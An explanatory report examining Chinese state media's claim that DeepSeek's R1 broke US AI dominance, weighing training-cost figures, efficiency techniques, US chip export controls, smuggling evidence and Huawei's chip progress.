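# Chinese state media's claim that DeepSeek broke the myth of US AI hegemony

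## What Chinese state media said about DeepSeek in early 2025

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence (AI) company in Hangzhou, eastern China, in July 2023. On 20 January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, a language model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. The company said that R1 roughly matched the leading models of OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, in mathematics, coding and reasoning. Xinhua (2025), China's state news agency, told foreign readers that R1 did so at a fraction of the cost. By 27 January DeepSeek's assistant had overtaken ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's US App Store. US technology shares fell sharply that day. Shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips behind modern AI, fell almost 17 per cent, and the company lost about $593 billion of market value, according to Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Shanghai news magazine. This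 was the largest one-day loss of market value by any company in US stock market history.

Chinese state outlets and commentators soon presented R1 as proof that American dominance in AI was an illusion. State media are outlets that the Chinese state or the Communist Party owns or runs, including Xinhua, Global Times, the broadcaster CGTN and China Daily. They also publish signed opinion pieces under a disclaimer, and retired editors and bloggers post on their own accounts, so it matters who made each statement and in what capacity.

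Much of the argument concerned compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, needed to train and run AI models. Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. DeepSeek said it had trained V3, the December 2024 model on which it built R1, with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800 for China, with slower chip-to-chip links than its H100, and could legally sell it there until October 2023. DeepSeek estimated that the computing time for V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, which excludes research, failed runs, staff and the purchase of chips. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. State media usually call this "open source", although DeepSeek did not publish its training data.

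### The statements in order

On 25 January, two days before the share sell-off, Xinhua published *China's AI advances thwart U.S. suppression policy* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a roundup from the World Economic Forum in Davos. It reported that Chinese progress had "significantly thwarted the U.S. suppression policy", a judgement it attributed to unnamed "industry observers". Most of the supporting sources it named were Western. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told the agency that China had lagged slightly a year earlier and had now caught up. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University said that the chip restrictions had forced Chinese engineers to train their models more efficiently. Ding's remark is narrower than the headline, since a policy can push engineers towards efficiency and still slow them down.

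On 28 January, the day after the sell-off, Hu Xijin wrote on the social network Weibo that DeepSeek "shook the myth of America's invincibility in high tech". He added that it had put an "explosive question mark" over the American habit of spending unparalleled sums to develop technology. Hu, a former editor-in-chief of Global Times, had retired and was writing in a personal capacity. Bloomberg's *Chinese Cheer DeepSeek as Tech Victory in Face of US Curbs* reported the post. The New York Times' *Inside China, DeepSeek Provides a National Mic Drop Moment* also quotes him as warning that US semiconductor policy towards China "may ultimately backfire".

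Global Times itself ran a report the same day, quoting a telecommunications industry observer whose name The Asia Business Daily's *Humble about 'DeepSeek' Success in China?* renders as Ma Zhihua. Ma said DeepSeek's success showed that the Biden administration's four years of control over China's AI and computing power had failed. Four years is the length of Biden's presidency; the chip rules were then a little over two years old. Ma said the rest of the world was concentrating on more compute, while China had found a cheaper route through optimisation. Ma also saw more room than before for the two countries to cooperate. Most of the official pieces likewise combine triumph with an offer of cooperation.

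CGTN followed on 1 February with a signed opinion piece by Andy Mok, a research fellow at the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank. An editor's note said the views were his own. In *DeepSeek recalibrates global innovation*, Mok compared DeepSeek to the Copernican revolution and argued that its success undercut the American belief that only democracy and free markets drive innovation. He also applied the Jevons paradox to the spread of AI. The paradox is that people often use more of a resource in total once it becomes cheaper to use. It implies that efficient models could raise the world's demand for compute, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that DeepSeek had made large data centres pointless.

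Two days later China Daily quoted Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry, as saying that DeepSeek had bypassed the "computing power trap" that the US had set for Chinese companies. On 4 February the Global Times published *What US should grasp from DeepSeek’s technological leap* (2025), a column by Ding Gang, a senior editor at the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. Ding argued that better algorithms, open-source communities and China's stock of data and engineers offered ways around a hardware blockade, and that Washington had overlooked them because it was "blinded by a desire for sustaining hegemony".

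*DeepSeek proves ‘small yard, high fence’ cannot hinder innovation* (2025), a Global Times editorial of 5 February, is the statement with the most official weight, since an unsigned editorial gives the paper's own position. The phrase "small yard, high fence" is Washington's name for its policy of tightly guarding a few critical technologies. The editorial said that attempts to monopolise technology and hold China back were "ultimately doomed to failure", and that DeepSeek had confirmed the paradox of "sanctions driving innovation". It was more restrained about the state of the race, placing China and the US together "at the forefront" and allowing that the next breakthrough might come from the American companies that DeepSeek had shaken up.

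On 11 February China Daily printed two pieces with differing messages. One, Zhou's (2025) *DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor*, was a column on the comparison of DeepSeek to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the US. Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, traced the comparison to Andreessen, an American venture capitalist. Zhou, who works at China Daily's research institute, treated it as a sign of the Western media's taste for drama. Zhou also attributed the claim that DeepSeek had "shattered Western illusions of containing China" to unnamed Western outlets, but then endorsed its substance and called China's rise "unstoppable".

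The other piece, a news report titled *Chinese startups giving more Western peers run for money* (Cheng, 2025), quoted a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences who said that Chinese startups were breaking American "hegemony" with independent innovations. Cheng also interviewed DeepSeek's chatbot and printed its answers as news. According to the chatbot, DeepSeek had a photonic computing prototype in a laboratory in Hefei and a homegrown supply chain of 278 firms. Language models readily invent such details, so the answers are not evidence about DeepSeek's hardware, and printing them as news shows how little checking some of the coverage received.

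### Where the word "myth" came from

The claim that DeepSeek broke "the myth of US AI hegemony" combines words that different people used about different things, and none of the pieces cited here joins "myth" to "hegemony". Hu's myth was American invincibility in high technology as a whole. Mok wrote that DeepSeek "debunks this myth", meaning the belief that the best AI requires immense investment, proprietary algorithms and secrecy. The Global Times editorial and Ding Gang's column describe hegemony as something Washington is anxious to keep and as a motive for its chip policy. The sub-heading of Cheng's report, "Companies break hegemony", is the closest match in an official outlet, but there the word refers to US attempts to contain Chinese technology.

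In Chinese, the claim would use the terms *shenhua* (神话, myth) and *baquan* (霸权, hegemony). The nearest match is in a science journal, where *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考* (Li, 2025) says DeepSeek broke the "superstition" (迷信) that an advantage in chip manufacturing amounts to hegemony in AI. It adds that Chinese companies were beginning to challenge Western hegemony in the field. Xinmin Weekly wrote that latecomers could break "compute hegemony" (算力霸权). On the Chinese-language site of Global Times, *锚定AI普惠“新坐标* (Huanqiu, 2025) credited DeepSeek with ending the industry's "path dependence" on piling up compute. In the overseas edition of the People's Daily, *How China Propels Global AI Innovation* (Yao, 2025) referred to breaking "the logic of computing power monopoly". The myth wording also appeared outside China, in a commentary from RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, which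 described DeepSeek as "shattering the myth of 'compute supremacy'".

Official outlets therefore made the argument in different words. The closest documented wording comes from a personal post by Hu. Chinese state media published far more about DeepSeek than these few pieces, though, and an official outlet may well have used the exact phrase.

Most of the statements above come from English-language editions, so they may make the coverage look more combative than it was within China. In a discourse analysis of Chinese official media on DeepSeek, Lupano found that texts for international readers put more emphasis on China's global competitiveness, while domestic texts presented the story as part of collective progress under the Party.

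### Caution inside China

Some of the clearest warnings against triumphalism came from official bodies. On 29 January, an essay from Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, spread quickly on Chinese social media. The Reuters reporters Baptista and Diviggiano attributed it to the provincial government's media office. *Official provincial commentary on DeepSeek*, from Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, identifies the publisher more exactly as the Publicity Department of the Communist Party's Zhejiang Provincial Committee. The essay was proud ("whatever others can do, we can also do it and even do it better"), but it criticised both overly triumphant and overly gloomy voices online and urged readers to leave "the narrow prism of triumphalism".

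Zhou's column quoted an unnamed Chinese economist who saw DeepSeek's success as open-source models surpassing closed ones, not as "China surpassing the US". Lan's *A deep dive into the AI pool* (2025), in the state weekly Beijing Review, stated that OpenAI "continues to lead in performance" despite its higher costs. An outside contributor to the Hong Kong edition of China Daily wrote that DeepSeek still relied on American chips and software and did not signify Chinese ascendancy. The bluntest assessment came later in February from an academic whom The Korea Times' *China is right to celebrate DeepSeek success but AI race isn't over* (2025) described as a prominent adviser to Beijing. He called DeepSeek a milestone that left the overall American lead in place, and said Beijing should be sober about still lagging far behind.

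State media also published doubts about the economics, sometimes alongside the celebration. The same issue of Xinmin Weekly that announced the end of compute hegemony also reported that Nvidia's shares had climbed back above their pre-crash level by mid-February. The magazine observed that even DeepSeek's algorithms needed compute, and that the efficiency revolution was drawing companies into a still more frantic race for it. On 27 February, Global Times' *Despite US pursuit of ‘tech cold war,’ DeepSeek drives potential for collaboration* (2025) welcomed a Reuters report that demand for R1 had sharply raised Chinese orders for Nvidia's H20, another chip made for the Chinese market. The paper offered this as an argument for trade, but in doing so it also acknowledged that DeepSeek's success had made Chinese companies want more American chips.

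### Amplification online

Graphika, a New York firm that analyses online activity, found that accounts of Chinese diplomats, embassies and state media had amplified coverage of the launch and promoted the idea that DeepSeek challenged US dominance in AI. They did so on X, Facebook and Instagram and on the Chinese services Weibo and Toutiao, according to *Chinese state-linked accounts hyped DeepSeek AI launch ahead of US stock rout*, a Reuters story in Business Recorder. Graphika also found a video on a YouTube channel that behaved similarly to Shadow Play, a coordinated pro-China influence campaign that Australian researchers had exposed in 2023.

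Discussion on X of DeepSeek's progress relative to ChatGPT rose slightly after the release on 20 January, then much more from Friday 24 January through the weekend, and markets fell on the Monday. This timing is suggestive, but it does not show that the campaign caused the sell-off. Reuters describes a rise in discussion on X generally, which includes posts by American engineers and investors as well as embassies. The state accounts were largely passing on existing press coverage, and over the same days anyone could see the app's popularity on Apple's chart. Investors also had a direct reason to sell, because if a good model could be cheap to train, American companies' data-centre plans might be too large. Bloomberg gave that doubt as the reason for the rout. Showing an effect on prices would require evidence that traders saw the state-linked posts and acted on them. Graphika's *DeepSeek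 Insights Featured In New York Times, Reuters* does not claim that the posts affected prices. The firm concluded that China can quickly mobilise many actors behind a story of its overtaking the US.

### How the story changed

The emphasis began to shift within a month. In an article of 21 February, Xinhua (2025) called the success of open-source models over proprietary ones the greatest takeaway from DeepSeek, and spent much of the article on international cooperation. The harder-line version of the claim still appeared in signed commentary. In *DeepSeek and Chinese model*, written for Xinhua and published in March, Xin (2025) argued that DeepSeek had refuted the Western dogma that "capital and hardware equal advancement", bypassed the sanctions and "exposed the fragility of hardware-centric dominance".

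By late 2025 CGTN's tone was defensive. OpenAI had accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. CGTN's *Innovation or 'theft'?* (2025) answered that distillation is a routine engineering technique and that DeepSeek's work contained real innovation. It denied suggesting that Chinese AI was "all-powerful". Its summary of the views of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, referred to "the fact that China still lags the U.S. by several months". This was a large concession from CGTN, which had carried Mok's essay in February.

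Other coverage focused less on rivalry. *China's Innovation Surge Rooted in Tradition* (Zhong, 2025), in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, linked DeepSeek to Chinese heritage by citing a scholar's description of a 17th-century encyclopedia of crafts as "a DeepSeek of 400 years ago". In July 2026, People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) rejected the idea of a power shift and defined the "DeepSeek Moment" as the sharing of affordable technology with poorer countries. Global Times had said in February 2025 that chip controls were failing. *Beyond Sputnik* instead said that they widen the global digital divide, which implies that they have some effect. Some Chinese developers were more pessimistic than the press. Egypt Independent reported in 2026 that Tang Jie, founder of the AI company Z.ai, thought the gap between Chinese and American models "may be widening".

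### Three claims in one

In early 2025, state media and commentators made three claims, about spending, export controls and the American lead in AI. Each needs a separate test, because any one of them could be true while the others are false.

Hu, Mok and Xin all claimed that building leading AI models does not require huge spending on compute. This claim rests mainly on the reported cost of V3's final training run. A weaker version, that better engineering can save a great deal of compute, could be true even if leading models still need large amounts of it.

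The controls claim, that US export controls had failed, was the one official outlets pressed hardest, from the Xinhua roundup to the Global Times editorial. It can mean that the controls did not stop a Chinese company from building a strong model, that they did not slow China down at all, or that they made Chinese companies stronger than they would otherwise have been. The editorial shifts from the first meaning to the third.

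Official outlets were vaguest about the claim that the US was no longer ahead in AI. The Global Times wrote of two countries at the forefront, Xinhua cited Tegmark for the statement that China had caught up, and Beijing Review still ranked OpenAI ahead on performance. The claim can be tested by measuring the capability lag, the number of months between a US model reaching a level of performance and a Chinese model matching it. If the US had lost its lead, the lag should have been close to zero in early 2025 and should have stayed there.

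## Did DeepSeek show that heavy spending on computing power is unnecessary?

The claim that American companies are wasting billions of dollars on compute is based on the idea that DeepSeek matched a leading American model for about $6 million. R1 did come close to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of late 2024, on the benchmarks that DeepSeek published. The $6 million figure is probably accurate too, but it is the price of one training run, whereas the billions pay for whole companies' chips and data centres.

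### What the $6 million paid for

The figure comes from DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company counted 2.788 million hours of H800 time and assumed a rent of $2 per chip per hour, which gives $5.576 million. Across 2,048 chips, that is about 1,361 hours each, or 57 days. DeepSeek acknowledged that the total excludes earlier research and trial experiments. The total also leaves out the building of a model from the R1 series, whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's last stage of training. The 5,000 hours listed for that stage are far too few to include that work.

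DeepSeek published its first estimate of R1's own cost only in September 2025, in a *Nature* article, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a total of $294,000, on top of the cost of V3. Most of that went on R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner that supplied part of R1's training material.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
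|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Preparing examples for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

Press accounts often confused the two models' figures. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* attributed V3's $6 million and 2,048 chips to R1. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* wrongly treated R1's $294,000 as the whole cost of an industry-leading model. It concluded that DeepSeek had "completely shot down" a forecast by Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, that a single model might one day cost $100 billion. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in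 Landmark Paper* correctly added the two models' costs.

*What went into training DeepSeek R1*, by the research group Epoch AI, found it implausible that DeepSeek had hidden a larger training bill, as some people suspected. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word) for each parameter in use. For V3 that means about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which DeepSeek's chips could have completed in the reported time at only 23 per cent of their peak speed. If anything, the run was expensive for a model of this design. This calculation relies on DeepSeek's own count of 14.8 trillion tokens. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, accepted the $6 million figure but noted that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the amount of text used to train it.

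R1 may also have benefited from OpenAI's spending. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, thought that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models, but it acknowledged that V3's training text, which came from the web, would have contained some AI-generated material.

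### The cost of the company

Patel and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimate DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them. This does not contradict the $5.6 million, which is what it would cost to rent 2,048 chips for 57 days. The larger sum is the price of about 50,000 Nvidia chips, which DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that spun it off. The two companies use them for research, training, serving customers and financial trading.

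The larger number is also much less certain. Patel and colleagues introduced their chip counts with "we believe" and were confident only that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek* reported that their firm put the server cost at $1.3 billion, and Amodei guessed that 50,000 such chips would cost around $1 billion. But even $500 million is about 90 times the cost of V3's final run.

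A fair comparison is between one training run and another. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that competed with V3, cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, it cost roughly four to nine times as much to train as V3. This ratio is uncertain because Amodei gave no exact number, runs a competitor and campaigns for chip controls. It still suggests a large saving, but one far smaller than the gap between $6 million and billions.

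### How DeepSeek saved compute

Much of the saving came from a design called a mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts. A selection step sends each token to eight of them, and one additional expert handles every token. The amount of arithmetic in training depends mainly on the parameters in use, so V3 needed about one-eighteenth as much as a conventional model of the same total size. The true saving is smaller, because a conventional model of that size would probably perform better.

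With this design, if a few experts receive most of the tokens, the chips that hold the other experts sit idle. DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable bonus in the selection step, lowering it when the expert was overloaded and raising it when the expert was underused. Because the experts are on different chips, data must also constantly move between chips, and the H800's links are slow. Epoch AI calculated that without careful management these transfers alone could have taken longer than the whole training run. DeepSeek scheduled them to run at the same time as the arithmetic.

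It also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which speeds up calculation and saves memory. DeepSeek said it was the first to demonstrate this on an extremely large model, although Patel and colleagues wrote that leading American laboratories had used the method for some time. Another technique made V3 cheaper to run by compressing the data it keeps in memory during a conversation, by about 93 per cent according to Patel and colleagues. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute to train as V3 and performed significantly worse.

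R1 added reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to success. DeepSeek used problems that software can mark, such as mathematics with a single numerical answer or code that must pass tests. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. The training method subtracted the group's average mark from each answer's mark and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If four answers are right and score 1, and twelve are wrong and score 0, the average is 0.25. Each right answer then gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the right ones more likely. This comparison replaces a second model that older methods train to judge the answers. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during this training.

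### What other researchers reproduced

DeepSeek published its method for R1 but not its training data or all of its settings. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) reviewed the many attempts to fill these gaps and found that other groups had reached comparable performance with open data. Several of those groups trained their models on answers written by R1, so their results show that reasoning ability transfers easily from one model to another but are not an independent test of how DeepSeek built R1.

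Two projects that applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model are better evidence. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B, a much smaller open-weight model by Alibaba that DeepSeek had used for the same experiment. *DAPO* (2025) scored 50 per cent on AIME 2024, against 47 per cent for DeepSeek's version, with half as many training steps. It scored only 30 per cent with the basic form of DeepSeek's algorithm, so DeepSeek's published description had left out details that mattered. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) used an older algorithm and beat DeepSeek's version on three benchmarks with a tenth of the training steps.

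Other teams can therefore reproduce the reasoning method cheaply, at least on smaller models. But none of them repeated V3's main training run, which accounts for most of the $5.87 million.

### Costs were already falling

The main objection to the conclusion is that reaching a given level of AI capability took less computing power every year before DeepSeek, and companies had responded by building stronger models. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) examined more than 200 model evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* presents the same result, which is equivalent to a nearly threefold reduction in compute each year.

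Suppose a company trains a model for $30 million. If chip prices stay the same, a competitor could match it a year later for about $10 million, and two years later for $3.3 million. But if the first company spends another $30 million after a year, it gets a model that would have cost $90 million a year earlier. Both companies benefit from the same progress, and the one that keeps spending stays ahead.

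A rough comparison using the same example also suggests that V3 was a good result within a familiar pattern of falling costs. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before Amodei wrote in January 2025, and DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024. If Sonnet cost $30 million, an equal model would have cost at least $10 million by then under the threefold trend, and V3 cost about half that. Amodei argued that V3 was only on trend, because he put the yearly gain at about fourfold and thought V3 was the weaker model.

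The size of the yearly gain is very uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which measured the price of running models instead of training them, found that the cost of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for training, with a range from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for models catching up to a level others have already reached, as DeepSeek did. If that estimate is right, V3 cost more to train than the trend would predict.

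There is also evidence that efficiency depends on spending. In one experiment that Epoch AI discusses, the advantage of modern model designs over an older type grew from about 6 times to 26 times as the training runs got larger. Those runs were tiny by commercial standards, so the pattern may not hold at full scale. If it does, a company that cut its compute would also lose part of the efficiency gain. Research uses compute too. Patel and colleagues reported that a team took several months to develop the memory-saving technique in V3.

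### Cheap followers

Those who think heavy spending is unnecessary can reasonably reply that even if only heavy spending can produce the best model, the spender may never earn the money back, because a follower can soon offer something similar for much less. When R1 appeared, DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI thought most of this difference came from OpenAI's profit margin rather than a more efficient model, and it expected the competition to hurt American companies' margins. Amodei partly agreed, telling the newsletter ChinaTalk that multiple players would soon produce models of that quality very cheaply.

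This argument about profit is weaker than the claim that the spending was unnecessary, since a follower still depends on another company to lead. The pressure on profit also comes from American companies. Google was already selling a reasoning model for less than R1, according to Patel and colleagues, who also suspected DeepSeek of selling at cost to win customers. How much a leader can earn depends on how long its lead lasts and how much extra customers will pay for the best model. Much of the money also buys chips that serve users, which a company needs however cheaply it trains its models.

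### What companies did next

American companies did not cut back their spending. In the weeks around the fall in Nvidia's shares, Meta forecast capital expenditure of $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025, Google's parent Alphabet forecast $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion. All three spent more than they had forecast. Early in 2026 Meta forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion and Amazon about $200 billion, together more than twice what they had forecast a year earlier. These totals include warehouses and other buildings, but the companies gave AI as the main reason for the increases.

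Demand for chips rose as well. Within days of the fall in Nvidia's shares, Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's models had already raised demand enough to affect the prices of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Nvidia's revenue kept growing after R1, led by its data-centre business. The higher spending shows that the people with the most at stake, who could study DeepSeek's methods in detail, did not conclude that they needed less compute. It does not prove that the money was well spent, since companies can all overbuild at once.

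Chinese companies reached a similar view. DeepSeek had many more H20 chips on order in January 2025, according to Patel and colleagues. In February 2025 Alibaba said it would invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent in the previous decade. In September its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company would spend more than that.

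## Did DeepSeek show that US chip export controls had failed?

DeepSeek showed that the controls had not stopped a Chinese company from building a strong model. Whether they slowed Chinese AI, or improved it as the Global Times editorial held, depends on how Chinese companies would have done with free access to the best chips, which nobody can observe. The available evidence is therefore indirect. It includes what Chinese developers say holds them back, how much compute they have, and whose chips and data they use when they can get them.

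### How Nvidia sold the H800 legally

The October 2022 rule blocked a chip only if it reached limits on both processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Processing power was scored as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip handled. Nvidia's A100 could do 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. Its links ran at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit for link speed.

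Nvidia therefore only had to get under one of the two limits. It turned A100s into the A800, a version for China, by blowing tiny electrical fuses on the chips to slow their links to other chips, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The H800 needed some redesign. It kept the H100's processing power, which was more than three times the limit, but lost over half of the link speed.

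| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB per second) | Could Nvidia sell it to China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | No, since October 2022 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | No, since October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,400 | 900 | Yes, until April 2025; then only with a licence |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Only with a licence, after a change of policy in December 2025 |

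US officials had assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip for China, and that Chinese buyers would have to use the V100, a chip from 2017, in the meantime. Former officials told CSIS that the government knew by December 2022 that these assumptions were wrong. It corrected the rule in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test, so that processing power alone was enough to block the H800. Nvidia sold more than $9 billion of products to China in the year before the correction, although that figure includes products few people use for AI.

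R1 is mostly a test of the 2022 rule. DeepSeek trained V3 a year after the correction, but on chips that Nvidia could sell legally before it, and AI chips stay useful for years. CSIS, which supports export controls, accepts that DeepSeek's success partly reflects the failure of the first version. R1 is much weaker evidence about the corrected rule, which was 15 months old when the model appeared. Still, supporters of the controls cannot dismiss the first version's failure as a drafting error, because companies look for a way around every version of the rules and Washington took a year to close this loophole.

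### Did DeepSeek also have banned chips?

DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s, and the model's design supports this. Its engineers worked hard to get around slow links between chips, which would have made little sense on H100s. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson for this argument, but adds that it does not show what other chips the company owned. SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous sources, estimated that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, including at least 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia has never been able to sell legally to China. DeepSeek would have a reason to hide such chips. In June 2025 Reuters reported that a US official had accused DeepSeek of having large numbers of H100s, and Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

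The public evidence does not settle the matter, but there was certainly a black market in chips. CSIS found no public sign of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, when buyers could still get nearly equivalent chips legally. Industry sources told CSIS that large H100 smuggling operations were under way by early 2024. Trade records also suggest smuggling. Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Customs figures from two countries often differ for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is hard to explain that way.

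Smuggling only partly supports the state-media claim. It is a failure of enforcement, so it supports the view that the controls leak, but buyers who pay smugglers evidently do not think that clever engineering has made the chips unnecessary.

### Did scarcity make DeepSeek better?

The law professor Angela Zhang, whom CSIS quotes, made the best argument that the controls backfired. She wrote that the US "inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation by limiting access to advanced chips. V3 gives this some support, since a team with plenty of H100s might not have bothered to work around slow links between chips.

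But this shows only that the controls changed what DeepSeek's engineers worked on, not that they left them better off. V3's other savings, from its mixture-of-experts design and 8-bit arithmetic, would help on any modern chip. American companies, which faced no such controls, were pursuing efficiency too. DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, had focused heavily on fast computing even before the controls, because trading firms make money by reacting sooner than their rivals. And since DeepSeek published its methods, American companies could use them on far more chips.

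CSIS also argues that the controls helped American buyers. Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so each chip it did not sell to China went to another buyer, usually in the US. CSIS also suggests that China might already have been ahead without the controls. This is speculation, and it is no better supported than the Chinese claim that sanctions helped China.

### What held DeepSeek back

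In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He was speaking to a Chinese audience, half a year before R1 made DeepSeek famous, and had little to gain by flattering American policy. CSIS also cites him as saying that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. That estimate looks too high for V3, whose engineers avoided most of the delay that the slow links would have caused, so his general complaint is better evidence than the estimate.

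DeepSeek also showed signs of a computing shortage once the public began using its models. In early 2025 it suffered outages and stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought it far more likely that DeepSeek had run out of capacity.

In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, as the Chinese authorities had encouraged it to do. DeepSeek reportedly could not complete a successful training run, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips for training. The report is consistent with other accounts of Chinese chips at the time.

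National figures also suggest that the controls had some effect. The US has acquired 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78 per cent of what buyers added in the first half of 2026, according to an Epoch AI study that Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese news site, reported in October. China has about 10 per cent of the computing power but about 18 per cent of the chips, so its average AI chip is a little over half as powerful as the world average. Epoch AI attributes this to reliance on weaker chip models and to the export rules. The rules cannot account for the whole gap in computing power between the two countries, because American companies also spend far more. The figures may also miss chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

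### Huawei's progress

If Huawei can replace Nvidia, the controls will have created the competitor they were meant to prevent. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about chip supply. Ren said he was leading more than 2,000 companies working to make China over 70 per cent self-sufficient across the semiconductor industry by 2028.

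Training on Chinese chips has made real progress since. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a team that included Huawei completed the later stage of training for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. This stage teaches a finished base model to follow instructions. Feng also noted that Chinese chips ran finished models well but still struggled with training in general. On 30 September DeepSeek released versions of its main programming tools for Ascend chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes Huawei's software as already mature and expects DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. In November the Chinese financial paper STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek planned to train its V5 model on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's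 *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) identifies the chip as the Ascend 950.

Training a leading model from scratch on Huawei's chips would be the strongest evidence yet for the Chinese position, but so far this is only a plan. Shan and Patel themselves write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", so it has a reason to make Huawei's chips work.

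The number of chips China can make may be a bigger obstacle than their quality. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the US. China can build many sites, so this comparison does not measure its total capacity. But Huawei's output depends on SMIC, the Chinese company that makes its most advanced chips, and export controls also keep SMIC from buying the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits. CSIS expected this to hold Huawei and SMIC at an older generation of manufacturing for many years.

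### Which chips trained the newer models

The US loosened its export controls before tightening them again. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule for licensing these sales case by case. The H200's processing score is nearly seven times that of the H20, the chip Nvidia had been selling in China. US permission did not guarantee sales, because Beijing had its own import restrictions, which protect Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, H800 and H200, still could not be sold to China without a licence.

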